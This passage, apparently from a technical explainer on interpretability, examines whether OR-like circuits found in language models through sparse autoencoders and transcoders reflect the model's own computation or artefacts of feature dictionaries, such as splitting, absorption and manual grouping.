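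The shared features may not need an OR. If the embeddings of "small" and "petit" already share a component for small size, a feature can read that component directly. But French "contraire" is more than one token in Haiku, so the model has to do some computation to combine the tokens before it can activate the shared features.

Lindsey and colleagues compared features on translated paragraphs and found that those near the beginning and end of the model were mostly specific to one language, while those in the middle were more often shared. Anthropic adds in its summary of the research that the shared circuitry increases with model scale. If models do combine languages through ORs, larger models may have more of these ORs.

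### Groups made by hand

Even a pruned graph can have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, so researchers group similar features into "supernodes" and draw each group as one box. In a prompt about the "National Digital Analytics Group", for example, three features respond to "Digital" in different letter cases and contexts. Ameisen and colleagues put them in one box because all three help the model write the letter D. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method produced all the groups they needed.

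Grouping features into boxes can create an apparent OR. The weight of an arrow between two boxes is a weighted average of the total input each feature in the second box receives from the first. Suppose the first box contains features A and B, the second contains X and Y, and X and Y have equal weight in the average.

| Circuit | A to X | B to X | A to Y | B to Y | Arrow between boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
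| Both inputs feed both outputs | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Two separate connections | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Both circuits have the same diagram. In the second circuit, A or B is enough to activate something in the second box, but neither X nor Y responds to both. The OR exists only because someone grouped X and Y in one box. Suppressing a whole box wouldn't reveal this, because it removes all the connections at once.

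A test with the word "during" suggests that this happens in practice. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but each feature fired on only some of the prompts. Features in larger transcoders were even more specific. A box labelled "say during" that groups these features would appear to respond to all twelve contexts, although no single feature in it does. All these features raise the score of "during", so the model's output combines the contexts.

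Some groups also contain features that don't closely match the group's label. The "Michael Jordan" box in a graph about basketball includes features for other celebrities and one that is more active on the word "synergy" than on Jordan's name. This problem affects the addition result less, because the plots show what individual features do. The harmful-request and multilingual results rely more on groups.

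### Open-weight models

Outside researchers can't repeat the experiments on Haiku because its weights aren't public. To study planning in open models, Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, built similar graphs for five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One of the circuits they found is structured like an OR.

The task was to complete sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an", because the word after it is "accountant". In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" are active before the model writes either word, and they activate features that promote "an". Many occupations in the dataset should lead to the same article, so the "say an" features could be an OR over words that begin with a vowel sound.

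Hanna and Ameisen tested the planned-word features over whole datasets instead of single prompts, and selected them automatically. They set the features to zero where a model had chosen the right article, and multiplied them by five where it had chosen the wrong one. Zeroing the features made "an" less likely and amplifying them made it more likely, but neither had much effect on sentences that required "a". Amplifying random features didn't help. The models seem to use "a" by default and need the planned word mainly to override it.

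The effects were much weaker when the researchers froze all the other features, so part of the influence passes through intermediate features such as "say an". This supports the proposed route from a planned word to its article. However, as in the Haiku studies, the researchers labelled and grouped the features by hand in a subset of the graphs. For an OR, the same "say an" feature would have to respond to each of "accountant", "engineer" and "architect", and the researchers didn't test for this.

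Steering the models with the planned-word features often produced the planned word but seldom the article. So "accountant" probably activates "say an" only if the sentence also calls for an article. This would be an OR inside an AND, as with harmful requests.

### Beyond the selected prompts

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present their case studies as examples of success. In a broader check, Ameisen and colleagues removed single features across 20 prompts in the 18-layer model. The graphs' predicted influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects on later features. This supports many of the individual arrows in the graphs, but removing one feature at a time doesn't show how inputs combine.

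The global weights don't depend on a choice of prompts, but Ameisen and colleagues found most of these connections hard to understand, apart from cases such as addition and refusals. The addition circuit shows that a larger model can combine specific features through an OR, but there is no good estimate yet of how often this happens.

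## Does the OR belong to the model or to the feature dictionary?

Most of the candidate ORs so far connect features that researchers found by training a dictionary, and another dictionary for the same layer could give a different list of inputs. The hypothetical "currently" feature in GPT-2 small was an extreme case. The layer only carried one direction forward, and the apparent OR came entirely from how the first dictionary had split that direction.

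### Feature splitting

When researchers train a larger dictionary on the same activations, several specific features often replace a single general one, which is known as feature splitting. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) gives an example from Gemma 2 2B, where an SAE with about 16,000 features had one for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". A later feature for words beginning with L would look like an OR of the two.

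This split follows a real difference between tokens, but a dictionary can also split a feature when there is no such difference. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues on synthetic data with exactly two true features. Over a wide range of sparsity penalties, a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed features had a lower training loss than the best two-feature dictionary. In GPT-2 small, Makelov and colleagues also found a property with two possible values spread over at least ten SAE features, most of which were active on different small sets of prompts with no obvious theme. A later feature that depended on one value of this property could easily look like an OR of several unrelated inputs.

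### Three words with a shared component

Features for related words may overlap because the model builds them from common parts. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson et al., 2025) starts from earlier evidence that a model represents "corgi" as the sum of a vector for "dog" and a vector for what distinguishes corgis from other dogs.

Suppose "former", "old" and "young" work the same way. They share a component $s$ for age or time, and each also has its own component $t_i$. All four directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and the residual stream contains $3s + 4t_i$ on each word. A fine dictionary could then have one feature per word, with direction $d_i = 0.6s + 0.8t_i$ and activation 5.

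Now suppose the layer leaves these components alone, and a coarser dictionary after it has one feature that reads $s$ with a threshold of 1. In terms of the earlier features, its activation is

$$g = \text{ReLU}(0.6 f_{\text{former}} + 0.6 f_{\text{old}} + 0.6 f_{\text{young}} - 1)$$

Each word gives $0.6 \times 5 - 1 = 2$. The activation counts would show a perfect OR, and the three virtual weights would be equal. Ablation would also seem to confirm the OR, because subtracting $5d_i$ removes the shared $3s$ along with the word's own component. But if the dictionary before the layer were smaller and had a single feature for $s$, the output would have only one input.

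Simple copying can't explain the OR in Pythia-70M, because that study's output dictionary described only what the MLP adds to the stream. However, the MLP could read the shared component and write the result in a new direction. Compare two neurons, one that computes $\text{ReLU}(s \cdot x - 1)$ and one that computes $\text{ReLU}((t_1 + t_2 + t_3) \cdot x - 2)$:

| Input to the MLP | Neuron that reads $s$ | Neuron that reads $t_1$, $t_2$ and $t_3$ |
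|---|---|---|
| the full vector for "old" | 2 | 2 |
| only the shared component, $3s$ | 2 | 0 |
| only the component specific to "old" | 0 | 2 |
| the full vector for "ancient" | 2 | 0 |

Both neurons fire on all three words, but only the second combines separate inputs. The first detects one property that the words already share. Saying that the first neuron fires on "former", "old" or "young" is still accurate, but the model combined the words earlier, probably when training gave them similar embeddings.

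The last row can be tested without intervention. If the output feature also fires on "ancient" and "elderly", the layer probably reads a shared component, though an OR with more inputs could also fire on those words. The tests in the second and third rows are more decisive. To run them, a researcher could estimate $s$ by averaging the vectors of other words about age and time, so that the estimate contains little that is specific to the three words under test.

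There is some evidence that real dictionary features share parts. Shi and colleagues report that Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 feature directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. The second SAE had only 2,304 features, with about four active for each direction, and explained 55% of the variance.

Muchane and colleagues build such a hierarchy into the dictionary. Each general feature has a small group of specific features that can be active only when the general one is. In a dictionary trained on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, a general feature for marriage had specific features for divorce and engagement. If the three words shared a general feature in such a dictionary, the apparent three-input OR could reduce to a single connection. That wouldn't show what the MLP reads, because the hierarchy is part of the dictionary's design.

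Conversely, a small dictionary can hide a real OR. If it has fewer features than the model, training can reduce the reconstruction error by merging features that tend to occur together, an effect called hedging. For example, redundant inputs such as "Paris" and French cities could become one feature.

### Absorption

Splitting still leaves features that are easy to recognise. In absorption, a general feature seems to have a clear meaning but does not activate on some of the cases that fit it, because a more specific feature represents its direction instead.

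Chanin and colleagues demonstrated this with four true features at right angles in a 50-dimensional space. Each had strength 1 when active. One was active in 25% of samples and the other three in 5% each. The researchers trained an SAE with four features on the sums of the active true features. When the true features fired independently, the SAE recovered all of them.

The researchers then made one of the rare features appear only when the common one did, still in 5% of samples. This imitates the relation between the word "short" and the property "starts with S". The SAE's feature for the common one switched off whenever the rare feature was present, and its direction for the rare feature became the sum of the common and rare features' directions. The other two features didn't change.

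The sparsity penalty explains why. The table shows the activations of the two SAE features, general first, with and without absorption.

| True features present | Share of samples | No absorption | Full absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 75% | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| general only | 20% | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| general and specific | 5% | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| average total activation | | 0.30 | 0.25 |

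Both versions reconstruct every sample perfectly, but absorption lowers the average activation by a sixth. If the SAE must keep every direction at length 1, the absorbing feature needs an activation of 1.41, and the average is 0.27, still below the 0.30 without absorption. Chanin and colleagues prove the general result for a family of solutions ranging from no absorption to full absorption. As Shi and colleagues point out, this doesn't prove that the best possible dictionary absorbs features.

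Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in Gemma 2 2B using prompts such as "dog has the first letter:". One SAE feature in layer 3 is active on most tokens that begin with S, but on "short" a feature for that word is active instead. The "short" feature's direction overlaps about a fifth as much as the S feature's with the "starts with S" direction, which the researchers found with a separate linear classifier. But the "short" feature fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes about the same amount along that direction.

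Shi and colleagues reported that removing the "short" feature lowered the score of the letter S, relative to the average of the other letters, by more than 6 logits. No other feature had an effect as large as 0.5 logits. The effect disappeared when Chanin and colleagues took the "starts with S" component out of the "short" feature and removed only what was left. The model therefore uses the information that "short" starts with S, even though the general feature is off.

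An OR read from such a dictionary can have a gap that the model doesn't have. If the dictionary after a layer has absorbed "short", the general output feature will seem to compute "any word that starts with S, except short". The "said" feature in Pythia-70M, which is active only when no quotation comes before the word, might have a similar explanation, though nobody appears to have checked. If a general output feature for "said" lost its quotation cases to a more specific feature, the fitted equation would need a negative weight to reproduce the gap, even if the MLP suppressed nothing.

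Absorption in the dictionary before a layer can create an apparent OR. Suppose a neuron reads only the "starts with S" direction. Both the general feature and the "short" feature contain that direction, so the neuron appears to compute "starts with S" OR "short". These two features would also never fire together, even though the word "short" always starts with S. So when inputs never fire together, the cause may be how the dictionary was trained rather than the text or the model.

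Absorption can also be partial. When Chanin and colleagues let the common feature vary in strength, its SAE feature activated at 0.22 instead of 1 when both true features were present at full strength. When the common feature's strength was 0.9, the activation fell to 0.12, and at 0.75 it was zero. If the SAE feature's maximum were 1, a cut-off at 20% of the maximum, like the one used for GPT-2 small, would count 0.22 as active and 0.12 as inactive.

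They found absorption in all the SAEs they tested, and more in larger and sparser ones. Shi and colleagues put the highest average rates at about 35% of the tokens whose first letter the linear classifier got right. They caution that the measure covers only first letters and depends on three hand-chosen thresholds. It may also miss cases, since it requires a single absorbing feature to have a much larger effect than any other.

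### Comparison with the MLP's neurons

The MLP's neurons are part of the model, so a gate that one neuron computes doesn't depend on the choice of feature dictionary. In October 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared 13 public transcoders with the neurons of the MLPs they approximate, in Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

These models have gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two readings of the residual stream:

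$$h_n = \sigma(g_n \cdot x)\,(u_n \cdot x)$$

The function $\sigma$ is close to zero unless $g_n \cdot x$ is positive, so large positive values of $h_n$ come mainly from inputs along $g_n + u_n$, and large negative values from inputs along $g_n - u_n$. The study therefore treats each neuron as two features, one for each sign of $h_n$. It calls a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder vector closely matches one of these input directions and its decoder vector closely matches the same neuron's output weights, up to sign. In the figures below, a close match is a cosine similarity above 0.7.

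In 11 of the 13 transcoders, neuron features made up a larger share of active features in the second half of the layers than in the first. In seven, they made up more than half of the active features in those later layers. The table shows four of the 13.

| Model | First half of layers | Second half of layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B (sparser version) | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 22% | 55% |
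| Llama 3.1 8B | 24% | 34% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 26% | 14% |

Neuron features are usually a small part of the dictionary, for example 7.2% in the later layers of Gemma 3 4B, but they fire much more often than the rest.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained pairs of transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random starting weights. They then counted the features in each transcoder that had a close match in the other.

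| Dictionary size | Features found in both runs | Neuron features among them |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 |

With a million features, only about 2% appeared in both runs. An OR that depends on one of the other 98% might disappear if someone retrained the transcoder. But this overlap depends on the training method. With a different activation function, JumpReLU, about 67,000 of 262,000 features recurred, and the dictionary had only 13,000 neuron features. A feature therefore doesn't have to match a neuron to be reproducible, though the study doesn't explain what the other stable features represent.

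The third comparison measured how similar the transcoder's gradients were to the MLP's at each token. In Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was about 0.3. The neuron features alone matched the MLP just as well, while the remaining features reached only about 0.05, which is a reason not to infer an OR from their weights. However, gradients give little information about an OR's threshold or cap, and the comparison didn't cover larger changes to the input.

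Some of the remaining features had also changed little during training. In one set of transcoders, their median similarity to their random starting direction was still 0.48. For a feature at the median, the random start accounts for about 23% of its squared length and would add accidental overlaps to any virtual weights.

The results are more encouraging for the addition features in larger models. In Llama 3.1 8B, most of the transcoder features that write to the part of layer 18's output used for addition were neuron features. Removing their contributions reduced the model's accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. The digit features in Claude 3.5 Haiku may also correspond to neurons, but outside researchers can't check. For "former, old, young", the study is only indirect evidence, because Pythia-70M is much smaller, lacks gated MLPs, and showed the OR in its second layer.

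### Features that single neurons miss

The best evidence that transcoder features detect things individual neurons don't comes from tests on bigrams, pairs of adjacent words such as "social security" and "public health". For each of 1,500 bigrams, Shabalin and Piotrowski selected the transcoder feature and the neuron in the first six layers that best predicted it. Then they checked whether the text that most strongly activated each selection contained the bigram. In Gemma 3 4B, it did for 75.6% of the transcoder features and none of the neurons.

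Small groups of neurons could still detect most bigrams, so the information was in the MLP even though no single neuron represented it. The transcoder's advantage also depends on its training method. For Qwen 3 4B, the success rate was 21.7% with a method that favours general features as well as specific ones, and 2.6% with a plain transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure to what extent the model itself represents the features that transcoders find in such cases.

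A neuron can also appear to compute an OR that the model may not use. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 fire on the word. One also fires on "transparent", another on colour words in general, and the third on similar-sounding words such as "ted" and "teddy".

One transcoder had features whose strongest examples were all the token "red". The output direction of one of these features was close to a weighted sum of four neurons, with a cosine similarity of 0.85, compared with 0.73 for the "red or transparent" neuron alone. In simplified form, the first two neurons combine as

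$$(\text{red} \vee \text{transparent}) \wedge (\text{red} \vee \text{blue} \vee \text{green} \vee \dots) = \text{red}$$

Each of the two neurons computes something like an OR, but a later layer that reads both together could respond only to red. "Red or transparent" would then describe one neuron accurately but be a poor account of how the model uses it. This example comes from a single prompt, and another transcoder for the same layer mostly reproduced the neurons with their mixed meanings. It still shows that an OR isn't meaningful just because it matches a neuron.

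### Random models and random dictionaries

Researchers usually label features by the text that activates them most strongly, but this can produce plausible labels even when the model is untrained. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model wrote a description of each sampled feature and then used the description to judge which tokens activated it. Features from the random models often scored about as well as those from the trained ones, although the gap was wider in Pythia-70M.

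In random models, features tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, whereas in trained models they became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. An input feature that fires only on "old" is therefore the kind that needs no trained layers. A feature for three related words might not need them either, if the words' trained embeddings share a component.

One random version in the study kept the trained embeddings and randomised everything else, so it would be a good control for the Pythia-70M OR. A researcher could train dictionaries before and after an MLP in that version and search for ORs in the same way. If ORs of related words were just as common, the MLP's trained weights wouldn't be needed to explain them.

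Another control keeps the trained model but limits what the dictionary can learn. Shi and colleagues describe experiments by Korznikov and colleagues in which part of the SAE stayed at its random starting values, or its feature directions could move only slightly. These SAEs scored 0.87 for automatic interpretability and 0.73 on a test of causal editing, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained ones. The rest of the SAE was still trained, so the controls weren't completely random. But an SAE with random directions did much worse at controlling GPT-2 small on the "Mary and John" task. Good descriptions of the inputs and output are therefore weak evidence that the dictionary has found the model's own features, while control over a specific computation is stronger evidence.

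### Checks that could separate the two explanations

The first check is to vary the size of the input dictionary while keeping the output feature fixed. If the layer reads one shared component, a small dictionary should have a single feature that predicts the output on "former", "old" and "young" about as well as the three specific features do. If the layer reads three unrelated directions, a small dictionary might have no feature for "young", but it is unlikely to have one feature that replaces all three. Finding more input features in a larger dictionary is less informative, because the inputs of a real OR can split too, for example into "old" for people and "old" for buildings.

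Retraining both dictionaries with several seeds would show whether the OR is an accident of one run. It wouldn't rule out splitting or absorption, because every run uses the same sparsity penalty, which can produce the same pattern each time. Failing to find the same three inputs in another run isn't conclusive either. Shi and colleagues note that in some studies, groups of features covered the same subspace in different runs even though the individual directions changed. Researchers should compare the subspace that the three inputs span, as well as each direction.

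The most direct check is to run the original MLP on the shared component and the word-specific components separately, at normal strengths and with the usual ablation controls, and measure the result along the output feature's direction. A researcher could also measure how much each neuron contributes to the output on each word. If the same neurons respond to all three words and the shared component alone is enough to activate them, the layer is detecting one property. If those neurons respond to the word-specific components, or if different neurons respond to each word and their outputs add up along the same direction, the layer is combining separate inputs.
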